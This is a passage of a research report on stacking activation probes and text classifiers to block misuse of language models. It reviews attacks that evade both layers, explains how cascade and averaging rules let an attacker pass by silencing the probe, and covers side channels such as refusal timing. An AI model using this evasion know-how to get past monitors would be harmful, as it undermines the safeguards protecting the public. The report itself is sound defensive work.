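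Bailey and colleagues avoided this problem in their behaviour term by using a harmful answer written in advance, but that doesn't help with an output classifier. The answer is fixed, so the classifier gives it the same score whatever the suffix is. If the classifier flags it, the attacker has to prepare a disguised answer instead, and any loss of usefulness from the disguise occurs before the search for a suffix begins.

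All of this matters mainly to attackers who rely on gradients. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) call current gradient attacks on language-model prompts unreliable and generally recommend searching over wording directly. A person or a language model proposes prompts and uses the defence's response to choose the next ones, so the search needs no gradient from either layer.

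*Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) used this approach against a probe that detects high-stakes conversations. The search can also include other criteria, such as keeping the conversation within a medical setting, and a low text-classifier score could in principle be another. An attacker who can only send text then has two scores to lower, and cannot use gradients to exploit the probe's special weakness to them.

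### Who writes the text that the classifier reads

With an exchange classifier, the third term becomes L_text(x, M(x)), because the classifier reads the prompt as well as the answer. The attacker therefore writes part of the classifier's input directly, and can fill it with text meant only to cause a classification error. With an output classifier, the attacker can influence the input only by getting the guarded model to write it.

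McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, chose output classifiers for their experiments because they worried that a prompt that fooled an input classifier would also fool an exchange classifier given the same prompt.

In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) tested five small text guards and found that attacker-written additions could lead a guard to grade the wrong part of its input, while the harmful request stayed in place and readable. For each guard, at least one type of attack caused the guard to pass 93% or more of the harmful items it had flagged without the attack.

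Kanwat then trained one guard to resist these attacks. The success rate of attack types left out of the training fell from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%. But a search with access to the guard's scores still beat it on 47 of 50 items. On 26 of those 47, harmless text with none of the attack's special structure also worked, so the guard had other weaknesses.

Kanwat measured only whether the guard cleared the text, not whether a model then gave a harmful answer. An exchange classifier also reads the model's answer, which might reveal the harm even if the prompt contains misleading text. The result is a reason for caution about classifiers that read attackers' text, but it doesn't give a failure rate for exchange classifiers.

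Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, favoured the exchange classifier over a pair of input and output classifiers. Red-teamers also found four universal jailbreaks against the pair, after an average of 27 hours each, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. But the pair's input classifier also read the attacker's words, so the comparison can't show how an exchange classifier would perform relative to an output classifier alone.

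A disguise that makes sense only alongside the prompt can fool an output classifier, which doesn't read the prompt. An exchange classifier does read it, but text in the prompt can mislead it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers could use both. An attacker would then have to fool both classifiers as well as any probe.

### Fooling a model and its detector together

For years, image recognition researchers have studied attacks that target two systems at once. Nasr and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner as showing that an attacker can fool an image classifier and its detector at the same time.

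Bailey and colleagues ran a similar experiment with probes. They trained 52 linear probes on different layers of an image classifier, each to identify the object in the picture, and then made small changes to 100 images. Probes on the early layers remained mostly accurate when the changes were optimised only to fool the classifier's final output, but when the researchers also optimised them to fool the probes, the accuracy of most probes fell to zero.

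This precedent suggests that an attacker can satisfy several terms at once, but it lacks the difficulties that a text classifier adds. The image classifier and its probes all respond smoothly to changes in the pixels, so the attacker can use a single gradient for every term. The goals also don't conflict in the same way, because an attacker who wants a picture of a cat labelled as a dog loses nothing if the probes label it as a dog too.

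In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors that look for prompt injections. They ran an automated search that used each detector's confidence score and verdict to improve its attempts. An attempt succeeded only if it got past the detector and made the model carry out the hidden instruction. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the detectors and 71% of the time against the other.

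Prompt injections are easier to disguise than harmful outputs. An injection detector checks an instruction, which the attacker can often word as a routine administrative step. Nasr and colleagues found that many of their successful injections did not look obviously harmful. An output classifier checks the help the attacker wants, and instructions for a weapon are harder to disguise without making them less useful.

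They also attacked circuit breakers, the internal defence that Bailey and colleagues had beaten with an embedding suffix. A text-only attack succeeded on every request they tested. Ordinary text can therefore defeat an internal defence, as freely chosen vectors can, although circuit breakers, unlike probes, don't produce a separate score.

### An attack on a pipeline of text classifiers

McKenzie and colleagues attacked Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, which they guarded with an input classifier and an output classifier. Each classifier was a smaller language model prompted with instructions and examples. An established jailbreak that rewords requests persuasively got no harmful answers through on a set of unambiguously dangerous requests. Their own attack, STACK, which targeted the components in stages and combined the results, succeeded on 71% of those requests.

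The attacker had no access to the components' weights but could tell which one had blocked each attempt. In another test, the researchers developed the attack on a stand-in pipeline and then used it on the real one, where it succeeded on 33% of the requests.

McKenzie and colleagues tried up to 40 rewordings of each request and counted the request as a success if any of them worked, so their 71% figure is not a joint pass rate of the kind described earlier. They also report the best of four versions of the attack. But their test favoured the defender in two ways. They set the thresholds so that the pipeline refused 15% of harmless requests, far more than a commercial service could accept, and they counted only answers that the judge gave its highest harm rating.

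STACK shows that an attacker can get an answer past an output classifier without making the answer useless, at least according to an automatic judge. But the classifiers in the test were fairly weak and read each answer only after the model had finished it. McKenzie and colleagues expect their transferred attack to fail against a classifier that reads the answer as the model writes it, because that classifier would reach the harmful content first.

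Neither Nasr and colleagues nor McKenzie and colleagues tested a probe paired with an output classifier. Their results suggest adding text classifiers won't stop a determined attacker who gets useful feedback. The results don't show whether a probe would be harder to include in the same search.

### One attack measured on a probe and a text classifier

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing both layers in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* They trained a probe to detect prompt injections in Qwen3-4B, then made a white-box attack that lowered the probe's score while keeping the model compliant. They ran the same attack through a text classifier it had not targeted. Both monitors used thresholds that flagged 5% of harmless prompts.

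| Monitor | Recall on plain injections | Recall under the attack on the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 100% | 47.5% |
| Text classifier | 62.5% | 60% |

The attack cut the probe's recall by more than half but barely affected the text classifier. This supports the view that activation attacks exploit something specific to the guarded model, but the same would happen if the attack had left the recognisable parts of the injection unchanged.

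Wen and colleagues report each monitor's recall separately, so the share of cases that both monitors missed under the attack could be anywhere from zero to 40%. It would be 21% if the monitors' misses were independent. Before the attack, the probe caught every case, so none got past both monitors.

The experiment used one small model and ran the text classifier on the prompt, not the model's answer. An attacker who also optimised against this classifier might do much better. Nasr and colleagues got past a detector from the same company more than 90% of the time when their search had access to the detector's score.

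### When the goals interfere

An attack that is good at getting requests past a classifier can be bad at getting harmful answers from the model. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) used Llama Guard 3 to screen 100 harmful requests before they reached a model. One attack got 53 requests past the screen, but the model gave harmful answers to only 16 of them. Another got only 14 past the screen, but the model gave harmful answers to 13 of them.

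McKenzie and colleagues found that STACK did worse against the model with no classifiers than the jailbreak it was built on, because the parts that fooled the classifiers also made the model's answers less helpful or less relevant. They had optimised each part in turn with little regard for the others, and they suggest that optimising for all the goals at once could reduce the loss.

Similar problems appear when an attacker has to fool two internal signals. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) tested three attacks on models trained to ignore certain passages of text. None of the attacks could preserve that hidden behaviour, evade probes and make a second internal signal look normal all at once. Training the model to evade the probes destroyed the hidden behaviour and much of the model's general ability, and newly trained probes still detected the passages.

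In another of the three, the attack met its target during training but failed against the real detector. It had changed the detector's baseline for comparison, which made the second signal look more unusual. An attack optimised against an imperfect copy of a defence can therefore appear to succeed but fail against the real defence.

These failures may reflect the methods used, and three attacks are too few to show that the goals are incompatible. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports an attack that sometimes got past both stages of a defence. JBShield uses a model's activations to detect jailbreaks, then alters those activations to steer the model towards a safe answer. The attack was designed for the detector, and it succeeded less often when the researchers added the steering stage.

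### What evading a probe costs

An attack that fools both layers may still make the model less capable. The part of that loss that comes from evading the probe is called the obfuscation tax. A harmfulness judge may not detect the loss, because an answer can sound detailed and dangerous but contain serious mistakes. Bailey and colleagues therefore measured the tax on a task whose answers they could check.

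The researchers asked Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model, to write database queries in SQL. With suffixes that hid this activity from monitors, the model still produced text containing SQL. To find out whether the queries worked, the researchers ran them on a test database and compared the results with those of a correct query.

The experiment also varied how many of the model's layers the attacker had to hide from a monitor, from only the first few to all 26. For all four kinds of monitor, the model wrote fewer correct queries as the number of monitored layers increased. The trend was clearest for monitors built on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features.

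These attacks were optimised for accuracy too, since their behaviour loss rewarded queries that matched correct ones. The researchers think a model can write SQL in many different internal states, but does it less well in some of them. Another possible explanation is that hiding from more layers makes the search harder, and a better search would recover some of the lost accuracy. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

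It's also unclear how much ability a model would lose on harmful tasks. Gemma-2-2B is very small and may have had little capacity to spare. A larger model might keep more of its ability, and the loss might be smaller still for requests that need recall more than reasoning. Bailey and colleagues' 90% jailbreak rate doesn't settle this, because it includes harmful answers whether or not they would work.

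*RL-Obfuscation* addresses the problem by setting a minimum answer quality. If a model trained to evade a probe averages less than 2.5 out of 5 on StrongREJECT, the evasion doesn't count as a success, because models that score this low usually give poor answers. This excludes the worst failures, but an answer with convincing errors could still score well.

### What disguising the text costs

Cunningham and colleagues measured how much a model's reasoning suffers under two attacks meant to evade text classifiers. The attacks split a request into pieces and disguised the answer. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4 questions in the same form from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other.

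The questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25% of them right. The model lost about 85% of its advantage over guessing under one attack and about half under the other. An attacker who needed expert help with a difficult problem would get much less of it, especially with the first attack.

These losses come from getting past both the input and output classifiers. To fool the input classifier, the attacks made the model reassemble the request from scattered pieces. Neither attack used a disguise whose meaning depends on the prompt, such as code names for chemicals, so the losses from that method could be larger or smaller.

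Cunningham and colleagues worried that, because one disguise lowered accuracy by 42 percentage points and another by only 25, attackers might be able to find one that lowers it less. Sel and colleagues' results support that concern for attackers who can fine-tune the model. They got disguised answers past text classifiers while Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on the same test fell only from 65.7% to 62.6%. However, none of the training methods they tried hid the content from a probe.

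That result is the strongest reason not to rely on disguise greatly reducing an answer's accuracy. However, it applies to people who can change the model's weights, and the method that lost little accuracy still didn't fool the probe. If the same attacker had also fooled the probe, the extra loss of accuracy would have directly measured the obfuscation tax on a disguised answer.

### Whether the two costs add up

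We found no experiment that measures both what an attacker gives up by evading a probe and what they give up by disguising text. The SQL and GPQA results can't be combined, because they come from different models, tasks and attacks.

As an invented example, suppose a model normally gets 60% of its database queries right. Evading a probe lowers this to 48%, which is 80% of its normal accuracy, and disguising the text lowers it to 45%, which is 75%. If each task lowers accuracy by the same proportion whether or not the model is also doing the other, the model will get 60% × 0.8 × 0.75 = 36% right when it does both.

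The result could be better than 36% if evading one layer also helps evade the other. Karne found that probes catch far fewer softly worded requests than blunt ones, so milder wording might lower both scores, and the attacker would then need less additional obfuscation. Milder wording might reduce accuracy very little, but an output classifier might still flag an explicit harmful answer.

The result could also be worse than 36%. To disguise an answer, a model has to work out the content and keep track of how to encode it. Hiding the content from a probe restricts the activations the model can use to do this. The two tasks might therefore compete for the same capacity, particularly in a small model. Sel and colleagues' failure to hide disguised content from probes is consistent with this, but their training methods may simply have been too weak.

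How much a loss of accuracy matters depends on what the attacker needs. Suppose a procedure has ten steps and every one has to be right. If the model gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole procedure is correct about 60% of the time. At 85% per step, this falls to about 20%. A modest loss of accuracy on individual questions can therefore make a long set of instructions much less reliable. The loss matters less to an attacker who can recognise mistakes and ask again, or who needs help with only one step.

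McKenzie and colleagues used 507 hours on a high-end graphics processor to develop STACK against the real pipeline, and 15 hours to develop the version they transferred from a stand-in. A well-funded attacker could easily afford either. Adding a probe would lengthen the search, but perhaps not by much if the attacker can work on each layer separately. The search would grow far longer if the attacker couldn't tell which layer had blocked a failed attempt, because they wouldn't know which term of the objective to improve.

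Researchers could return to SQL to measure the combined loss without producing anything dangerous. They would pair a probe with a text classifier, both detecting SQL, then compare the model's accuracy when it evades neither, only the probe, only the classifier, or both. To check whether the queries work, they could remove any disguise and run them. The attacks should use real text, so that the result applies to more than white-box attackers. Researchers should also repeat the test on larger models, because a loss of accuracy that protects a model with 2 billion parameters might largely disappear in a more capable one.

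## How the layers are combined decides whether both must be fooled

Fooling both layers may take an attacker considerable effort, but only some systems require it. When an attack hides the activations and leaves the text plain, the probe gives the exchange a low score and the text classifier gives it a high one. The outcome then depends on how the system combines the two. Some rules let either layer block the exchange, while others let a low probe score override the classifier or keep it from running. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published designs in which a low enough probe score decides the outcome.

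### Either layer can block

Let z_p be the probe's score and z_c the classifier's, each taken before the sigmoid. The strictest rule gives each layer its own threshold:

flag if z_p > t_p or z_c > t_c

An attacker has to get both scores below their thresholds, because harmful output gets through only when both layers miss it, as in the formula for joint misses at the start. Even a very low probe score can't make up for a classifier score that is too high.

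As with Karne's pairs, false alarms add up under this rule, so each layer needs a stricter threshold than it would have alone. Suppose a developer can accept 10 false alarms per 10,000 harmless exchanges and allows each layer 5. If both layers flag 2 of the same exchanges, together they flag only 8, leaving 2 of the allowed 10 unused. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in a detector with several signals, and recovers the unused allowance by setting the threshold based on how the signals behave together on harmless text.

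The classifier also has to read every exchange, which takes a lot of compute in long conversations. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that the amount of text a monitor reads grows with the square of the conversation's length if it rereads everything at each check. For ten messages of equal length, that means reading 55 messages' worth of text instead of 10. Developers can avoid much of this repeated work by storing the classifier's earlier computations, as Cunningham and colleagues do.

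### A low score can cancel a high one

Averaging produces a single score from both layers:

flag if w × z_p + (1 − w) × z_c > t

In Anthropic's production system, the probe has a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. As an invented example, take a threshold of zero and an attack that gets −5 from the probe and +4 from the classifier. The average is

0.55 × (−5) + 0.45 × 4 = −2.75 + 1.80 = −0.95

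The exchange passes, and the attacker has done nothing to the text. The classifier alone would have flagged the exchange, since a score of +4 corresponds to a 98% probability of harm. With these weights, any probe score below about −3.3 cancels a classifier score of +4, and a still lower probe score could cancel a higher classifier score.

Averaging the two scores also corrects false alarms, which is much of the reason to do it. But a harmless story that the classifier misjudges and a harmful answer with obfuscated activations can produce the same pair of scores, so no choice of weights can separate them.

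An attacker can also get through by fooling only the classifier. A disguised answer that scores −5 on the classifier and +3 on the probe still passes, because the average is −0.6. With averaging, the attacker therefore only has to lower the combined score, through whichever layer is easier to fool. Cunningham and colleagues did not test averaging against attacks built to push one score as low as possible.

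### The probe decides what the classifier reads

Cascades have a long history. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 system by Viola and Jones for detecting objects in images, in which a cheap first layer rejected most candidates and left the ambiguous ones for costlier layers. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) claims to be the first work to put an activation probe in front of a language-model monitor. In the simplest version, the system passes every exchange that scores below an escalation threshold e, and the classifier decides the rest:

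flag if z_p > e and z_c > t_c

Because of the "and", an attacker who fools either layer gets through. The share of harmful cases missed is

P(miss) = P(probe misses) + P(classifier misses) − P(both miss)

Suppose a probe misses 10% of harmful cases and a classifier independently misses 5%. If either layer can block, 0.5% of harmful cases get through. In the cascade, which blocks only what both layers flag, 14.5% get through. If an obfuscation attack makes the probe miss everything, 5% get through when either layer can block, and 100% get through the cascade. Independence helps when either layer can block, but it slightly hurts the cascade. If the 10% that the probe misses included everything the classifier misses, the cascade would miss only 10%.

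A cascade reduces false alarms. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives an example from automated searches for security flaws, in which 5% of the candidate findings are real. A first model flags 90% of the real findings and 30% of the others, so 14% of what it flags is real. A second model then accepts 85% of the real findings and 10% of the others, which raises that share to 57%. The improvement disappears if the second model repeats the first one's mistakes. Even when it doesn't, the share of real findings that get through falls from 90% after the first check to 76.5% after both.

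A cascade could keep the protection of the "either" rule by sending the classifier everything that the probe did not flag. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) calls this policy "screen" and the policy of sending only flagged cases "confirm". Nearly all traffic is harmless, so screening avoids few classifier calls. At the escalation threshold of Anthropic's production system, screening would send the classifier 94.5% of traffic, compared with 5.5% for confirming. The paper also warns that an earlier cascade evaluation combined the detection rate of one policy with the cost of the other, which no single system could have achieved.

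### Two published cascades

Anthropic's production system combines a cascade with averaging, so the weighted average applies only to exchanges that the probe has escalated:

flag if z_p > e and 0.55 × z_p + 0.45 × z_c > t

Cunningham and colleagues publish the weights but not the thresholds. In the invented example, the probe's score of −5 might well have been too low to trigger escalation, in which case the classifier would never have produced its score of +4.

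The escalation threshold also limits how far a low probe score can pull down the average. Suppose the escalation threshold is −2, the final threshold is zero, and the system combines the scores at the moment of escalation. The probe then contributes at least −1.1 to the average, so a classifier score above about 2.4 is always enough to flag the text. Averaging in such a system therefore does little to help an attacker whose text is plainly harmful. The larger weakness is below the escalation threshold, where the classifier doesn't run.

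Kramár and colleagues describe an experimental cascade that uses two thresholds on the probe's score. It passes prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends only those in between to a language model, whose verdict alone decides the outcome. Both layers read only the prompt, so neither checks the answer to a prompt that passes, even if that answer is harmful.

The table applies each rule to four invented pairs of scores, with final thresholds of zero. Anthropic's rule escalates scores above −2, and Google DeepMind's sends scores between −2 and 2 to the language model. The classifier's score stands in for the language model's verdict.

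| Probe | Classifier | Either can block | Weighted average | Anthropic's rule | Google DeepMind's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | +4 | Flag | Pass | Pass, classifier not run | Pass, classifier not run |
| −1 | +4 | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| −1 | +1 | Flag | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| +3 | −5 | Flag | Pass | Pass | Flag, classifier not run |

The "either" rule flags all four only because the table uses the same thresholds for every rule. If its false positive rate had to match that of the other rules, its thresholds would be higher and it might miss the pair with −1 and +1.

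Both cascades pass the exchange in the top row, which is the one an obfuscation attack would aim for. Before Anthropic researchers built the production system, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) that if an attacker can get the weak model to classify a prompt as harmless with high confidence, the prompt will never reach the stronger model. They suggested including the first score in the final one, as Anthropic's production system now does, or having the first layer sort cases into harmless, harmful and unsure, as Google DeepMind's cascade does. Neither change helps when the probe's score is very low, because both systems still pass the exchange without sending it to the stronger model.

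Research on other cascades supports this. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) showed that a cascade can lose its individual classifiers' robustness guarantees, and that an adversary can exploit this. *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) argues that cascades of language models are generally more vulnerable under attack than their strongest member, because weaker members decide some cases.

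### Why developers accept the gap

Cost is the strongest reason. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues write the cost of a cascade as

C = C₁ + f × C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of running each stage on one exchange and f is the share of harmless traffic that reaches the second. Set C₂ to 1. Anthropic's earlier cascade had a text classifier about a third of that size as its first stage and escalated about 10% of traffic, so its cost was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. In the production system, the probe costs almost nothing and 5.5% of traffic goes on, for a cost of 0.055. The ratio is about 8, which matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

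By the same formula, running the classifier on every exchange would take about 18 times as much computation as the production system. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to serve Claude Opus 4. Without the cascade, it might add nearer 18%, not far below the 23.7% added by Anthropic's first-generation classifiers. A monitor as large as the language model it guards would add even more. Kramár and colleagues note that such a monitor could double the cost of the service, while their cascade cost about a fiftieth as much as using Gemini 2.5 Flash alone.

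Reducing false alarms is a weaker reason to use a cascade than it first appears. A cascade lets the first layer make many mistakes because users don't see escalations. In Anthropic's trial, the system flagged 0.05% of traffic, so only about one escalated exchange in 110 would have ended in a refusal. But Anthropic's single exchange classifier, which read everything, had refused 0.038% of production traffic. The comparison is loose because the two systems guarded different models at different times and used different thresholds, but it suggests that a developer willing to pay to run the classifier on every exchange could keep refusals rare without a cascade.

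Developers can also argue that outsiders would struggle to exploit the gap because they have only black-box access, and that repeated attempts may draw attention to the account. The attacker also has to keep the probe's score low throughout the answer, because the production probe continues scoring as the model writes.

The escalation threshold also makes the attacker's task harder. A probe that only escalates can be much more sensitive than one that blocks by itself, which must rarely flag harmless traffic. If harmless scores followed a bell curve, the threshold for flagging 0.1% of them would be 3.1 standard deviations above the average, and the threshold for escalating 5.5% would be 1.6. An attack that just gets past a stand-alone probe could therefore still trigger an escalation. Bailey and colleagues measured recall at 1% false positives, which corresponds to 2.3 standard deviations,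 so some of their successful attacks might have reached the classifier in a system like Anthropic's. However, their objective rewards pushing the score further down, and an attacker who knew about the cascade would keep lowering it.

### Safeguards against a silent probe

The simplest response is to lower the escalation threshold. Cunningham and colleagues did something similar in their earlier cascade, setting the first stage to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming. Doubling escalation from 5.5% to 11% would double the production system's compute, but on the bell-curve assumption it would lower the threshold by less than 0.4 standard deviations. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) recommends measuring detection separately for each family of attacks, because a good average can hide a family that mostly gets through. For a cascade, this would mean measuring how many attacks of each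 family reach the classifier.

Developers could also choose which conversations to escalate by subject. Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI uses a fast first tier to check whether content concerns biology, then a more compute-intensive monitor to look for harm. Hiding that a conversation is about biology may be harder than making a dangerous biology question look innocent. However, the second tier has to process a lot of ordinary coursework and research. Code names may also defeat a topic filter, since a conversation that calls reagents food flavourings could pass for one about cooking.

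Sending a random sample of the unescalated traffic to the classifier would give every exchange some chance of a second check, whatever the probe's score. Neither Anthropic's paper nor Google DeepMind's describes doing this, so it is an inference from how cascades work. If the probe escalates 55,000 of a million exchanges, sampling 1% of the remainder adds 9,450 classifier runs, an increase of about 17%. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges, the sample produces about 9 false alarms.

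If a classifier with 95% recall checks a 1% sample of answers, it has a 0.95% chance of catching a particular harmful answer. If an attacker obtains 100 such answers, the chance of catching at least one is a little over 60%. Sampling is therefore useful mainly against sustained misuse, and only if the developer investigates the account or the method after a catch. It is less effective against an attacker who needs only one answer or spreads the requests over many accounts.

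The classifier would have to judge the sampled exchanges by itself. If the system averaged in the probe's score as usual, the exchange with scores of −5 and +4 would pass again.

Kramár and colleagues describe alternating at random between two pairs of thresholds, but they do this to reach a cost between those of the two pairs. If one pair sends 4% of cases to the language model and the other 8%, using each half the time sends 6%. A prompt whose probe score is below the lower threshold of both pairs still passes every time, so this doesn't replace a random sample.

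In a system that averages, a confident classifier could be allowed to decide alone:

flag if w × z_p + (1 − w) × z_c > t or z_c > t_high

With t_high at 3.5, the classifier's +4 would block the exchange whatever the probe's score. The only published precedent among these designs is partial, because in Google DeepMind's experiment the language model's verdict overrides the probe's only within the middle band. Adding the override to a weighted average is this report's inference. The override prevents the probe from correcting the classifier's most confident false alarms, so the developer has to accept more refusals or raise another threshold. It also doesn't help with exchanges that the classifier is never run on.

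A developer could cover those exchanges in real time by letting either the probe or a small text classifier trigger escalation. An attacker would then have to fool both just to avoid the second stage. This too is an inference, though Anthropic has used each kind of first stage separately. Adding a small classifier of the size in its earlier cascade would raise compute from 0.055 to at least 0.39, about seven times as much, and the extra escalations would add to that.

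Review after the conversation is easier to arrange because nobody is waiting for the result. A developer could run the text classifier on stored exchanges when computers are idle, or use a slower and more accurate model on some of them. Anthropic has published a broadly similar practice, a self-assessment layer in which Claude marks conversations for later review. Running a separate text classifier offline on exchanges the probe passed is this report's inference. Reviewing everything would take as much computation as running the classifier live, and storing conversations reduces users' privacy. By the time a review finds a harmful answer, the attacker already has it.

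### Hiding which layer refused

The stronger version of STACK, the staged attack on a pipeline of text classifiers, relied on knowing which component had blocked each attempt. McKenzie and colleagues found that an attacker could learn this directly from the API for Claude Opus 4 and could infer it for GPT-5 from indirect signs over successive queries.

STACK recommends making all refusals look alike, for instance by having the guarded model write the refusal even when a classifier made the decision. It also recommends running every stage even if an early one raises a flag, so that the time to a refusal doesn't reveal which stage caused it. To hinder attacks developed on stand-in models, it says developers should restrict access to their safeguard models, avoid releasing close relatives of them, and build them from private data or unpublished models. The STACK experiments did not test how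 much these measures help.

Uniform refusals require some extra computation. They also leave honest users unable to tell a classifier's mistake from the model's own decision, which makes false alarms harder to contest. Running the remaining stages after a flag adds little computation overall because flags are rare. Restricting access makes it harder for outside researchers to test the safeguards.

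In a cascade like Anthropic's, uniform refusals hide less from an attacker than in STACK's pipeline. The system can block an exchange only after the probe has escalated it, so an attacker who knows the design and recognises a safeguard's refusal knows that the probe's score was too high. The attacker can then work on fooling the probe alone. Making the refusal look like the model's own would still help, because the attacker couldn't be sure that any safeguard had acted.

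Timing can also reveal an escalation that doesn't end in a refusal. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that a second stage adds delay for the small share of inputs that reach it. If users can measure that delay, an attacker could learn whether the probe's score was above the threshold and use that to search for prompts that score lower. No published attack appears to have done so. A developer could prevent it by delaying every answer equally, which would slow responses for all users, or by running the classifier on everything, which would lose the compute savings that justified the cascade.

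## Whether probes can be made to resist obfuscation

A cascade is weakest when its probe misses an attack, because the text classifier then never runs. A probe that resisted obfuscation would fix this. Developers can try to build one by retraining the probe on attacks, training the model so that its activations stay readable, or choosing monitors that are harder to fool. Each approach has made some attacks harder to carry out, but none has stopped an attacker who has the model's weights.

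### Retraining the probe on every past attack

Bailey and colleagues tested retraining in the contest mentioned earlier, which ran for more than 70 rounds. In each round, the attacker optimised an embedding suffix that jailbroke Llama-3-8B and fooled the current probe. The defender then retrained the probe on activations from that suffix and all the earlier ones. The researchers used an MLP probe and an ensemble of mean-difference probes, both with enough capacity to learn many attacks.

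After each retraining, the probe had perfect recall on all the suffixes found so far, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain why the attacker could keep finding new ones. The last suffix still got scores as low as those of harmless text. Jailbreak rates stayed high against the MLP. Against the ensemble, they varied more and averaged about 50%, which the researchers suspect was because some searches happened to fail.

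Bailey and colleagues conclude that there is no single direction in which harmful requests always move the activations. If there were, a few rounds of the contest should have been enough to find it. They also conclude that there are arguably more harmfulness directions than the contest had rounds.

A defender who adds one linear boundary at a time may need many rounds against an attacker to enclose the harmless activations. Suppose an ensemble flags a vector whenever any of its members does, so that each member rules out everything on one side of a flat boundary. Enclosing a region then takes at least two boundaries on a line, three in a plane and n + 1 in a space of n dimensions. One layer of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 activation values per token, so enclosing the harmless activations there would take at least 4,097 boundaries, and seventy would fall far short.

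However, an unguarded direction helps the attacker only if the model still writes harmful text when its activations move that way, and the contest didn't measure how many separate activation patterns allow this. An MLP might learn to flag only a small area around each past attack, and the next attack would then need to move only a short distance. The attacker's 70 successes could therefore come from 70 distinct ways of representing a harmful request, or from one large region that the defender learned to flag a little at a time. The defender loses the contest either way, but in the second case more varied training data might teach the MLP to flag much of the region at once.

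The researchers also plotted the activations in two dimensions. From round to round, the attacks moved around inside the cluster of harmless activations. The retrained probe could still distinguish all the old attacks from harmless text, so the attacks' activations must have differed from the harmless ones in dimensions that the plot leaves out.

The contest's setup favoured the attacker. The probes read only the last prompt token, which comes after the suffix, so the attacker had only one position to control. Probes that read the answer are harder to fool, but the contest didn't include them. The attacker also had white-box access to each new probe. Seventy rounds can't prove that the attacker would never run out of patterns, although Bailey and colleagues saw no clear sign that the defender was improving.

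An outsider would have to learn about each new probe by trial and error, which can still work if the feedback is good. In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, GPT-5 wrote high-stakes conversations and was told which ones the probe had missed. The probe missed 8% of the first batch and 64% of the conversations from the second half of the run, although its average AUROC on unfamiliar datasets was 0.91. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the three open models used as attackers, didn't improve at all, so the result depends heavily on the attacker.

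A developer could run the same kind of search before release and retrain the probe on what it finds. The experiment did not include retraining. GPT-5 also learned to cause false alarms, raising the share of harmless conversations that the probe flagged from 20% to 88%. A developer who retrained only on missed cases could make that problem worse. These results cover one concept, and a language model supplied the correct labels.

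Retraining a probe on fresh data is not enough if the data leave out the attack. *RL-Obfuscation* trained a model to evade a linear probe only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, then trained a new probe on the altered model using examples without the trigger. The new probe did slightly better than the old one but failed in much the same way. A developer therefore has to find the attack, or a similar one, before retraining can help.

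### Training the model to stay readable

Retraining the probe leaves the model as flexible as before. Bailey and colleagues also tried to make the model less flexible, using a method they call obfuscated adversarial training. They train a probe and freeze it, then repeatedly search for embedding suffixes that fool it. After each search, they update the model's weights so that the frozen probe gives the right verdict on the attacked inputs. In outline, the method tries to solve

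min over θ of max over s: ℓ(D(R_θ(x + s)))

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a harmful request, s is the attacker's suffix, R_θ gives the model's activations with those weights, and D is the frozen probe. The loss ℓ is large when the probe scores the case as harmless. The attacker chooses the suffix that maximises this loss while also trying to jailbreak the model, and training adjusts the weights to minimise the worst-case loss. If training succeeded completely, the model could not write a harmful answer without producing activations that the probe recognises.

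Training can only use the attacks that its own search finds, so the researchers tested the finished model against a longer search:

| | Llama-3-8B | After obfuscated adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find the attack, on one GPU | About 10 minutes | About 10 hours |
| Jailbreak rate | 95% | 35% |
| Probe's recall at 1% false positives | 0% | 0% |

The training made the attack about 60 times slower to find and much less successful, but it did not help the probe catch the attack once it had been found. Ten hours on one GPU is also little compute, and the attacker has to run the search only once because the suffix is universal. Bailey and colleagues expect that a longer search, or one that gave more weight to jailbreaking, would succeed more than 35% of the time.

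Other training methods that act on activations have not made models easy to monitor either. Latent adversarial training teaches a model to behave well despite perturbations to its activations. Bailey and colleagues still jailbroke a model trained this way while fooling its monitors, as they did with one trained using circuit breakers.

In September 2026, a researcher published an analysis of two small Llama 3.2 models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, trained with a version of obfuscated adversarial training. Six frozen linear probes read each model's answers, with a threshold that flagged 5 of 500 harmless examples. The attacker had white-box access and could alter the input vectors of the whole prompt. The table shows the results as the attacker searched for longer, with harmfulness scored by StrongREJECT from 0 to 1.

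| Length of search | 1B model: caught by probes | 1B model: harmfulness | 3B model: caught by probes | 3B model: harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 22% | 0.68 | 62% | 0.77 |
| 2 times as long | 2% | 0.73 | 35% | 0.76 |
| 4 times as long | 0% | 0.77 | 13% | 0.76 |
| 8 times as long | 0% | 0.81 | 0% | 0.81 |

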